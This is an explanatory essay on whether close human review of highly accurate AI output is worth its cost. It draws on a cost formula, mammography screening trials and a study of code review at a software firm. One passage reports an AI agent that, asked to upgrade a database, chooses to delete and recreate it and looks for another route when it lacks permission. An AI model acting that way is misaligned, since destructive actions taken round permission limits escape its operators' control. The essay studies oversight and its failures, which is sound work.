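# Is thorough human review of reliable AI output wasteful or harmful?

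## Full review, reliable output and when a check pays

In human review of AI output, a person examines what an AI system has produced, such as a diagnosis, a contract summary or a block of code, before anyone acts on it. Engineers call this a "human in the loop". Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Review was easy to justify when systems were often wrong. As they have become more accurate, checks have found fewer errors, and researchers, engineers and consultants now disagree over whether a person should still look closely at every output of a system that is almost always right.

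In *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint on measuring the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who give the same model the same job, a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. Without AI, the brief would take an hour and a half. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Lijo argues that the faster analyst has saved nothing yet, because someone will have to deal with the wrong figures later. If every figure in the draft had been right, as would nearly always happen with a good enough model, the careful analyst would have spent close to half an hour confirming correct figures. She might also have misread a filing and replaced a correct figure with a wrong one. The client sees a name on each brief but cannot tell which analyst checked.

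Critics make three arguments against thorough review. First, it is wasteful, because checking takes time and money and almost never finds an error when errors are rare. Second, it is harmful, because reviewers also make mistakes, and a person who overrules a very accurate system will often be wrong. Third, much of it is liability theatre, which serves mainly to show that someone checked or to supply someone to blame. Defenders reply that review provides a safety margin against the rare, unforeseen failure that costs more than all the checks combined. They add that review preserves competence, because people who stop examining the work lose the ability to do it (researchers call this deskilling) and to notice when the system fails.

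The word "review" covers several activities, and the charges of waste and harm don't apply equally to all of them. In full review, a competent person examines every output closely enough to find errors before anyone uses it, as the analyst with the filings open did. In selective review, people examine only some outputs, chosen by estimated risk or at random. The firm might have someone trace only the figures that the model marked as doubtful, or fully check one brief in twenty. Sign-off is a person's formal approval of an output, whether or not that person examined it. Both analysts signed off, but only one had reviewed the output.

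The interdisciplinary framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. In real-time oversight, a person halts or overrides a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people monitor results in bulk and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Full review is a form of real-time oversight, while checking a random sample of finished briefs is mainly systemic, because its chief use is to show how often the model errs. Someone can therefore oppose full review and still want more oversight of the other kinds, as some critics do.

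### Who holds which position

Jakob Nielsen, a usability expert, makes the bluntest case that human review is wasteful and harmful. In *When Humans Add Negative Value*, Nielsen (2025) writes that the human-in-the-loop paradigm "must die or be drastically reduced". On waste, he compares an AI that is right 95% of the time, instantly and almost for free, with a human–AI team that is right 96% of the time after thirty minutes of expensive labour, and concludes that the organisation will rightly automate. In his example, the team spends fifty hours to avoid one error per hundred outputs. That is too much work for spotting fake hotel reviews but well worth it for drug doses, so his conclusion depends on how serious an error is, which he does not estimate. On harm, he relies on experiments in which a person and an AI together scored below the AI alone. He exempts creative work, and he would let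 people choose what to do while giving AI much of the judgement about how to do it.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that people who must repeatedly approve the actions of an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own) get worse at it. They start by doing a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compares them to nurses who answer every alarm on their first day but miss the real emergency after weeks of false ones.

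This argument does not depend on the AI being reliable. In the same interview, Brandwine describes an agent that, asked to upgrade a database, settles on deleting and recreating it, and looks for another way when it lacks permission. He wants tighter controls elsewhere, including fixed bans on destructive actions, a ceiling on each agent's privileges, permissions limited to the task, and "accountability end to end", under which whoever deployed an agent answers for any outage it causes. He criticizes relying on sign-off, but he does not share Nielsen's view that the machine does best when left alone.

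The Next Web counts Google, Microsoft and IBM on Amazon's side, but their statements differ a good deal. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud described a shift in cyber defence towards AI that people oversee without approving each action. Satya Nadella of Microsoft argued for turning a company's workflows and judgement into AI systems that improve with use. IBM asked for human accountability at every stage of development and warned that a human in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". Of the three statements, IBM's is the closest to the charge of liability theatre.

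Among the defenders, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue for both replies. On the margin, they point out that agents take wrong actions, some of them irreversible, and that testing before deployment cannot identify every way a flexible system may fail. On competence, they cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less fit its operator is to take over. But they also concede that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long stretches of approving an agent's steps wear down the attention and skill the job requires, and that inspecting outputs alone will not reliably catch an agent's errors. They call for enforced breaks, regular work without AI, and seeded errors, which are known mistakes planted among the outputs to test whether the reviewer is still paying attention.

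Mitchell and her co-authors agree with Brandwine that approvals become less effective with repetition, but they propose a different remedy. They would rebuild the reviewer's job around human attention, while he would put less weight on approvals and more on permissions and ownership. Mitchell and her colleagues answer the objection that better-aligned systems will make oversight obsolete by arguing that it relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that safety frameworks and laws demand oversight now.

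Other defenders of oversight also have doubts about it. Gaube and colleagues note that people increasingly regard it as a critical "and perhaps final" safeguard, but also that it can add errors and biases, and that it creates an illusion of control in which overseers carry responsibility without the power to prevent harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which looks for the conditions under which oversight works, finds the research mixed. It also describes a more basic difficulty, which is that many AI systems are meant to decide better than human experts, yet the law gives people the job of correcting them.

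### Three senses of "reliable"

Both sides argue about "reliable" systems, and the word can mean at least three things. A system may have a low error rate, which is the share of its outputs that are wrong. It may make few serious errors. Or its errors may be predictable, so that people know which outputs to suspect.

A low error rate guarantees neither of the other two properties. For example, two hypothetical systems might each get 1% of 10,000 outputs wrong. In one, all 100 errors are misspelled names that cost $10 each, or $1,000 in total. In the other, 99 are misspelled names and one is a $1 million payment to the wrong account. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the second pattern, in which most failures are benign and some are catastrophic, as common among agents. A similar problem arises in text recognition, which is usually scored by counting wrong characters.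 In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) objects that this score treats a wrong letter in a paragraph of prose much like a change from 1,250.00 to 12,500.00. He would require review of every document until the system met separate limits on errors in amounts, signs, identifiers and similar fields, however good its overall score.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same distinction for agents. They observe that an agent that fails on predictable tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. They tested fifteen models on two benchmarks for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The models predate February 2026, and newer ones may do better. The paper leaves severity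 out of its overall score because an average would hide the danger of a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) is a small but direct test of whether errors can be predicted. It ran four models on six document tasks of a kind that financial firms do daily, and measured how well each model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation). On summaries of real public filings, accuracy was 96.4% and the separation score was 0.520. About one item in 28 was therefore wrong, and the model's stated confidence gave a reviewer almost no help in finding it.

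Ahuja's other result points the opposite way. When the model simply did the task, the reviewer had no signal of where the errors were likely to be, so keeping the remaining errors under 1% meant inspecting 100% of the output. When the model also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, even though accuracy was slightly lower (94.8% against 96.2%). The exact numbers deserve little weight, because four of the six tasks used synthetic documents and the reduced share kept errors under 1% in only 17 of 20 cases. No human reviewers took part either, so the calculation assumes reviewers would correct every error in the output they inspect.

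### The value of checking one output

Whether a check pays depends on a handful of quantities, and one line of algebra puts them together. The expected value of checking one output is

V = p·d·L − (1 − p)·w·M − c

Here p is the error rate, and d is the catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects. L is the loss a caught error would have caused, minus the cost of repairing it. The wrong-override rate, w, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes, and M is the loss from each wrong override. The cost of the check itself is c. The claim that review is wasteful concerns c, and the claim that it is harmful concerns the term with w and M.

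In an invented example, a reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 0.5% of correct outputs. An uncaught error costs $1,000, a wrong override costs $400, and a check costs $4.

| Per output checked | Error rate 1% | Error rate 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss that the reviewer prevents (p·d·L) | $6.00 | $0.60 |
| Loss from wrong overrides ((1 − p)·w·M) | $1.98 | $2.00 |
| Cost of the check (c) | $4.00 | $4.00 |
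| V | +$0.02 | −$5.40 |

At an error rate of 1%, the check roughly breaks even. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the check loses $5.40, because the reviewer costs almost as much as before while the benefit shrinks to a tenth. For the check to break even at 0.1%, with the other numbers fixed, an uncaught error would have to cost about $10,000.

A reviewer can never save more than p·L per output, which is $1 at the lower error rate. A reviewer who costs $4 is therefore wasteful at that rate, even if they catch every error. Review would also be harmful there even if it were free, since with c set to zero the check still loses $1.40. The same is true, with losses of different sizes, at any error rate below about 0.33%.

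A missed cancer or a misdirected payment can easily cost more than the example's $10,000, but higher stakes settle the matter in favour of review only if M, the cost of a wrong override, stays fixed. Where stakes are high, a wrong override is often costly too, because a reviewer who can miss a cancer can also dismiss a correct finding. If M stays at 40% of L, the cost of an uncaught error, as in the example, then the check doesn't pay at an error rate of 0.1% for any value of L, since the reviewer destroys more than three times as much as she saves. As the stakes grow, c becomes negligible, and review pays when p·d·L exceeds (1 − p)·w·M. With the example's rates, a wrong override would have to cost less than about 12% of what an uncaught error costs for review to pay.

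Manufacturers faced a simpler version of this problem decades ago. In 1986 the quality engineer W. Edwards Deming proposed a tipping point between inspecting none of a supplier's parts and inspecting all of them. With a perfect inspector (d = 1 and w = 0), V is above zero whenever p exceeds c/L, which is in effect Deming's tipping point and comes to 0.4% in the example. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) calls this the all-or-none rule and notes that it holds only under certain assumptions. If every part in a batch is equally likely to be bad, V has the same sign for each of them, so the choice is to inspect all or none. Lean production follows a similar practice. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), a factory accepts proven items from trusted suppliers without inspection and inspects every unit of a new item until things improve.

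Published rules for AI output differ mostly in how they treat the reviewer. Lonkar's rule favours review over immediate acceptance when q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the probability that the output is right and r is the probability that it is still wrong after review. His r combines the errors a reviewer misses with those she introduces. If a wrong override costs the same as an ordinary error, the two formulas agree, and the example at a 1% error rate then shows a loss of $2.95 per check instead of the two-cent gain. Lonkar also recommends logging separately the machine errors that reviewers corrected, the machine errors they accepted, the correct outputs they needlessly changed and the cases they passed upward. An organisation that kept such a log and audited a sample of it could estimate both d and w.

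In Lijo's model, a reviewer catches more errors the longer she checks. The time needed to find an error follows an exponential distribution with a mean of five minutes, a repair takes ten minutes, and an error that gets through adds 600 minutes of work later. The best length of check is then about twelve minutes if the system errs 10% of the time and about four if it errs 2% of the time. Below an error rate of roughly 0.85%, it is best not to check at all. Above that threshold, a reviewer who knows the true error rate lets errors through at the same 0.85% rate however good the system is, because she checks less as it improves. Improvements therefore save time but don't reduce the errors that get through until the system's error rate falls below the threshold. The model assumes that the reviewer never spoils a correct draft. If she sometimes did, checking would stop being worthwhile at a higher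 error rate.

Managers cannot set the detection rate d and the wrong-override rate w independently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee other models, uses two terms from signal detection theory that apply equally to people. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell flawed outputs from sound ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of trouble she needs before she rejects one. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious moves the criterion, so they catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs. In the textbook version of the theory, with two normal curves of equal width, the reviewer in the example would have to accept a wrong-override rate of about 2.3% to catch 80% of errors. At an error rate of 1%, V would then fall from two cents to about −$5.30. Only better sensitivity, from training, time or clearer evidence, improves both rates. There is also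 evidence that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, in which case d falls along with p. If d fell to 30% at the lower error rate, the break-even loss would double to about $20,000.

So far every output has had the same p. Where errors are predictable, the decision to review an output should depend on that output's own p. Suppose that the system with the 0.1% error rate handles 10,000 outputs, makes ten errors, and marks 500 outputs as doubtful, including all ten errors. Full review loses about $54,000. Reviewing only the marked 500, where the error rate is 2%, gains about $3,000. If the marks carry no information, so that the 500 have the same error rate as the rest, reviewing them loses about $2,700. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proposes a procedure that ranks cases by the expected saving from review, taking the reviewer's own mistakes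 into account, and sends the top ones to people until the budget runs out or the expected saving reaches zero. The procedure depends on accurate probability estimates, and the confidence scores in Ahuja's summaries were plainly not accurate.

No one knows p at the outset, either. Lonkar calculates that an auditor who finds no errors must check about 2,995 outputs to claim with 95% confidence that a system errs less than once in a thousand, and more if the outputs resemble one another. That assumes the auditor sees every error. One who catches 60%, like the reviewer in the example, would need to check nearly 5,000. A firm that drops full review because its system is reliable must therefore have done a good deal of careful checking first, and will need to do some afterwards if the system or its inputs change.

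### What the formula leaves out

The formula values one check on one output and treats the reviewer's skill as fixed. But next year's catch rate depends on how people review this year. V omits a benefit if close examination keeps reviewers skilled, and it omits a harm if hours of approving correct outputs dull them, as Mitchell and colleagues believe. People on the two sides would disagree about whether the omitted effect is positive or negative.

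V also leaves out accountability, because it counts only the errors a reviewer corrects. The law often requires something else. Under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, a person subject to certain automated decisions can demand human intervention, whether or not a human would have decided differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour lead back to a human who understood it and could influence it, so that somebody can bear responsibility. A sign-off by someone who examined nothing hardly meets that condition, but full review may not be the only way to meet it. Amazon's logs record that an agent acted "on behalf of Eric", which gives each action an owner without an approval at every step.

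V also depends on whose losses it includes. As Lijo remarks, a missed error often harms somebody other than the person who failed to check. A lender pays for its reviewers, for example, but a wrongly refused applicant bears the loss from a mistake. V can then be negative for the lender alone but positive when the applicant's losses are included.

The formula also treats errors as unrelated, whereas software tends to repeat the same error. Suppose that the ten errors among the 10,000 outputs all come from one fault, such as a supplier's new invoice layout that the system misreads every time. Whoever catches one can stop the rest, so an early catch is worth several times L. This strengthens the case for some review more than the case for full review. A reviewer with a 60% catch rate who checks a random tenth of the outputs, at a tenth of the cost, has a 46% chance of noticing the fault within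 the first 10,000 outputs and a 71% chance within 20,000, though the errors continue until she does.

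## The cost of checking output that is almost always right

In the break-even formula, c is the cost of one check, which for skilled reviewers is often higher than their wage. When a hospital has too few radiologists, each scan one of them reads takes time from something else, perhaps an earlier biopsy for another patient. Economists call the value of the best alternative given up the opportunity cost, and the argument that thorough review is wasteful depends on it. Skilled reviewers are scarce, and their time has other good uses. When a system is nearly always right, they spend most of their reviewing time confirming correct output. An organisation can drop some of the checks and lose little, so it should do so and move the reviewers to work where they do more good.

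The last step assumes that somebody moves them. If a hospital frees a radiologist's afternoon and the radiologist spends it on paperwork, patients don't benefit.

Breast screening is a good test of the argument because researchers have run large trials of reading mammograms with fewer checks, and they can later count many of the cancers that readers missed.

### Two readers for every mammogram

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening programmes, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German version, in which the two radiologists read independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague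 at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries. Eisemann and colleagues expect the workload to grow because guidelines now also recommend screening women in their forties and early seventies.

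Most mammogram readings also confirm that nothing is wrong. Among 52,872 Swedish women whose mammograms two radiologists read without AI, 355 (fewer than seven in 1,000) had a cancer found at screening or in the following two years. But a rule that declared every mammogram normal would have been right 99.3% of the time and missed every cancer. High overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that checking is unnecessary. The argument that review is wasteful holds only if software can pick out a group of mammograms in which cancer is much rarer than in the rest.

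In the German study, software tagged mammograms as normal when it rated them highly unsuspicious, and radiologists still read them. In the AI group, where at least one of the two radiologists used the software, 154,891 mammograms carried the tag. Radiologists sent 8,032 of them to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. That is one cancer in about 7,700 mammograms, compared with one in 64 among the mammograms without the tag.

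Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged mammogram and 67 seconds on each of the others. If two radiologists read every mammogram at those speeds, they spent about 3,360 hours on the tagged mammograms, or 168 hours per cancer found, and about 2.4 hours per cancer found on the others.

That comparison makes the waste argument look stronger than it is. A radiologist who stops reading tagged mammograms can't find cancers elsewhere at 2.4 hours each, because colleagues already read the suspicious ones. The value of the freed hours depends on how they are used next. Here it could be considerable, since 3,360 hours would cover the double reading of about 120,000 more women at the study's average pace.

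For every cancer that radiologists found among the tagged mammograms, they also put about 94 women without cancer through further tests. Even if the radiologists' time were free, reading these mammograms would be worthwhile only if the benefit of finding one cancer at that point outweighed the harm of 94 needless recalls. Many people would accept that trade, but it is much less one-sided than spending a few minutes to find a cancer.

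The twenty cancers are also only those that radiologists found. Both they and the software will have missed others, and the study's minimum follow-up of 200 days was too short to count most of those. The tag may also have made radiologists less careful. In the control group, where neither reader used the AI software, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the software had rated normal, or one in about 4,300. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the software, so the difference between the groups may come from those choices. Some of the paper's authors work for Vara, which sells the software.

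### What MASAI found

The German radiologists still read everything, but MASAI, a randomised trial at four Swedish sites, reduced the number of readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups, and they analysed the results for 105,915. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, so a person still read every mammogram in both groups.

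Reading workload fell by 44%. If that figure counts readings, the average mammogram had about 1.1 readers instead of two, so nearly nine in ten women had only one reader.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round. They are the best available count of what the readers missed, although some grow only after the mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI arm (82 cancers) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control arm (93 cancers), a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

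MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method could be worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set, in this case 20%. The confidence interval means, roughly, that the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Because 18% is less than 20%, AI-supported reading counts as "non-inferior". If the upper end had been 21% more, it would have failed the test, even with the same estimated 12% drop.

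The margin reflects a judgement about how much loss is tolerable. An 18% rise would mean about one more interval cancer for every 3,200 women, and the people running a programme that cuts its reading by nearly half may or may not consider that small. MASAI shows that a larger rise is unlikely, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

The reported 12% fall is not established, because the confidence interval does not lie wholly below 1. The p-value of 0.41 means a gap at least this wide would turn up about two times in five even if the two schemes were equally good. A trial would need roughly eleven times as many women to have the usual 80% chance of confirming a true fall of 12%. ecancer's report, based on the journal's press text, nevertheless states that AI support "reduces" these diagnoses by 12%. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*,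 calls the difference nonsignificant.

The same caution applies to the headline-making result on aggressive cancers. There were 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes in the AI arm and 59 in the control arm. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. A rough calculation from them gives a ratio of 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 1.08.

The evidence of a gain is stronger for sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught. It was 80.5% in the AI arm (338 of 420) and 73.8% in the control arm (262 of 355; p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the programme cleared, was 98.5% in both arms.

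Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI arm, but that arm had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each arm, so most of the 76 were probably tumours that would otherwise have come to light after the two years, or never. Finding a tumour early can save a life, but it leads to needless treatment if the tumour would never have caused trouble. The European panel believes that finding the extra cancers was mostly useful, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. A further round of screening would help to settle this, but MASAI covered only one (AJMC, 2026).

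On the whole, the result supports the argument that thorough review is wasteful. A programme cut its mammogram reading by more than 40% and found more cancers, with no rise in false positives. However, the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and all the sites used the same AI system and one type of mammography machine.

### Mammograms that nobody reads

A Spanish trial called AITIC went further and left the low-risk mammograms to the software. Between March 2022 and January 2024, a team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot ran two reading schemes in parallel on the same 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, no radiologist read the mammograms that the software rated low risk, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest, about a third of the total. Every woman also had the ordinary double reading, so none had to rely on the software alone.

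*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that the AI scheme cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%. The scheme found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, against 6.3 with ordinary reading, a rise of 15.2% (95% interval 6.6% to 24.4%). The recall rate rose by 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%) and did not meet the non-inferiority criterion. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the recall rates as 4.8% with ordinary reading and 5.5% with AI, but wrongly states that the rise was non-inferior.

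Among the 31,301 women, the AI scheme detected about 31 more cancers and led to about 220 more recalls. Around one in seven of the extra recalls found a cancer, slightly better than the one in eight among ordinary recalls. A programme could reasonably accept that, but recalls also take up radiologists' time, which a figure for reading workload leaves out.

Results also differed by image type. With standard digital mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered picture, detection and recall both stayed about level while workload fell by 65.5%. The tomosynthesis result is the simplest support for the waste argument in either trial, but it comes from a subgroup, and a smaller sample can hide a modest loss.

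AITIC can't show what would happen to women if a programme used the AI scheme alone. When either scheme found a cancer, the woman presumably went on to treatment, so later interval cancers can't be attributed to one scheme. Only a trial that assigns each woman to one scheme, as MASAI did, can compare interval cancers between schemes.

### Fewer checks and better readers at the same time

Both trials reduced the number of readings and gave the remaining readers software that pointed out suspicious areas, so AITIC's rise of one detected cancer per 1,000 is a net figure. It would be the same if leaving mammograms unread lost no detections and the software support added one, or if leaving them unread lost 0.3 and the support added 1.3. In the second case, a programme that kept the support and still read every mammogram would find more cancers than AITIC's did.

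MASAI has the same gap. Its AI arm did better than double reading without AI, but no arm had two radiologists read every mammogram with AI support. The trial therefore doesn't show how much a screening programme that already has the software would lose by dropping the second reader.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares MASAI with two other trials, which are useful because each changed mainly one thing. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, a single radiologist read each mammogram with or without AI support, so the number of human readings stayed the same. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and the radiologists read without seeing its results.

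| Trial | Readings by people in the AI scheme | Did the readers see the AI's results? | Cancers detected, compared with the usual scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MASAI | One or two, by risk | Yes | +29% |
| AITIC | None or two, by risk | Yes | +15% |
| AI-STREAM | One, as before | Yes | +14% |
| ScreenTrustCAD | One instead of two | No | +4% |

AI-STREAM suggests that support alone can raise detection by about as much as AITIC's whole scheme did. In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing a radiologist with independent software did not reduce detection, which rose by 4% (interval from 0% to 9%). The software without either radiologist found 2% fewer cancers than the two radiologists (interval from 7% fewer to 4% more), which was also non-inferior. People still judged suspicious cases at a consensus conference. The review advises against pooling the trials because they addressed different questions.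 The comparison in the table is similarly loose because the countries, readers and software all differed.

The German study comes closest to isolating the effect of removing human review. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI tagged "normal", keeping everything else the same, including the AI support for the remaining readers. Cancer detection was then 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when people read every mammogram. The recall rate was 15% lower than without AI, compared with 2.5% lower when people read them all. If the calculation is right, reading the tagged mammograms added very little to detection. But the calculation comes from an observational study and relies on the cancers that radiologists found.

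Together, the screening studies support the claim that a programme can remove a large share of its readings and miss few cancers as a result, provided that good software chooses which readings to remove. They provide weaker evidence that the hours saved do more good elsewhere. Gommers told ecancer that using AI "might shorten the waiting times for patients". Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the saving frees time for complex cases, but he also pointed out that the trial had not evaluated cost-effectiveness.

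Software that sets aside mammograms probably saves a smaller share of reading hours than of readings, because the ones it sets aside are quicker to read. In the German AI group, the tagged mammograms were 59% of the total but took only about 46% of the reading time.

### When output grows faster than reviewers

The number of mammograms depends on how many women a screening programme invites, so reducing the number of readings frees up radiologists' time. In software development, AI increases the amount people have to check, and reviewers may have no spare time to reassign.

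Naito (2026) states in *Flow-by-Flow* that proper review is possible only while the number of outputs, multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs, stays within the time reviewers have. Past that point, an organisation must slow the flow of output, leave some of it unread or read each item less closely. Naito shows that if the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while hiring adds a fixed number of reviewers, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however much slack there was at the start. If the load grows 30% a year and there is no other hiring, doubling the number of reviewers delays this by only 2.6 years.

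Better accuracy does not remove the problem, because the number of errors that get through depends on volume as well as on the error rate. Suppose output grows to 3.1 times its old level and stretched reviewers catch 30% of errors instead of 60%. The error rate would then have to fall by more than four-fifths to keep the number of uncaught errors constant.

Naito's model is theoretical, and he calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. He limits it to fields such as patent examination and peer review, where anyone can submit work and no mechanical test can settle whether it is right. He excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, which explains why the screening trials look so different. Software only partly meets his conditions, because automatic tests catch some errors and a company can tell its engineers to produce less.

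*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling, within twelve months, the number of pull requests each of them merged.

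Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. AI use accounts for only part of this increase, a factor of about 1.46 in the researchers' main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month. The number of active developers also rose, so the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

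The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were about 310 at the end, so the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. Reviewers did more work than before, writing comments on about 65 pull requests rather than 39, but the number of pull requests grew faster.

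The figures fit the capacity argument fairly well. With 3.1 times the volume and 1.5 times the reviewers, the number of reviewers per pull request fell to about 48% of its old level. The share of pull requests with a human comment fell to about 54% of its old level, close to what one would expect if each reviewer had a fixed amount of attention. After the mandate, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author.

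### Errors that surface late

The available measures showed no damage from thinner review. The merge rate stayed roughly flat, and reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. Someone who thinks full review is wasteful could fairly point out that people stopped reviewing about a fifth of the company's pull requests without visible harm.

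He and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion, that there was no sudden drop in quality. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality because a lenient or automated reviewer lets more changes through whether they are good or not. The share of reverts can fall because there are more pull requests of other kinds. Neither measure counts defects that users encounter, outages, or code that becomes harder to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times. The researchers had no records of which fault each fix repaired, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones.

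Problems also had little time to appear. The share of pull requests written by AI rose fastest after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so much of the thinly reviewed code was less than six months old. The Swedish trial needed two years of follow-up to count the cancers its readers had missed, and the company kept no comparable count of errors.

Thin review can do harm that goes unnoticed for a while. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. An office that tracked only the number of applications it processed would have seen an improvement.

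A late error does not by itself show that full review would have been worthwhile, because a reviewer might have missed it too. The company's human review was also thin before AI arrived. About half of all pull requests were approved without comment both before and after the mandate, and the study can't show how many of those approvers had read the code. If few had, the company lost less than the fall from 89% to 68% suggests.

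It could also have chosen to go more slowly. The target counted merged pull requests, so it rewarded volume regardless of review. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. In policing, where the shortage of staff hours that made AI attractive also limits review, Relins and Birks (2026) go further in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. They recommend pausing operational use of general-purpose AI, the kind built on large language models, until there is adequate evidence that it is safe.

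## Whether reviewers catch rare errors

More reviewers or a slower flow of output would give people more time to check, but the extra time is worthwhile only if they find errors. If reviewers miss most rare errors, full review is wasteful even when they have plenty of time, and it provides little of the safety its defenders promise. Experiments on human attention suggest that people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

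### Targets that almost never appear

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment modelled loosely on baggage screening. Volunteers looked at displays of overlapping, semi-transparent objects on a noisy background and reported whether any of the objects was a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when tools appeared in half the displays, 16% when they appeared in one in ten, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

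Some of these misses happened because volunteers pressed the wrong key. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let volunteers go back and correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe's group then repeated this with harder pictures, closer to X-rays of real bags, and volunteers still missed many of the rare targets. A reviewer who approves outputs with one click could misclick or overlook an error, and an undo button would help only with misclicks.

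The evidence on professionals is mixed. In 2003, David Gur and colleagues varied the share of chest X-rays with an abnormality between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on radiologists, though all the reading took place in a laboratory. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added a set of mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. They also had radiologists read the set in a single session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during ordinary work and 12% in the session.

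If the catch rate of the reviewer in the worked example falls similarly, from 60% to 30%, when the error rate falls to 0.1%, she prevents only $0.30 of loss per output. The loss per error at which review breaks even then doubles to about $20,000.

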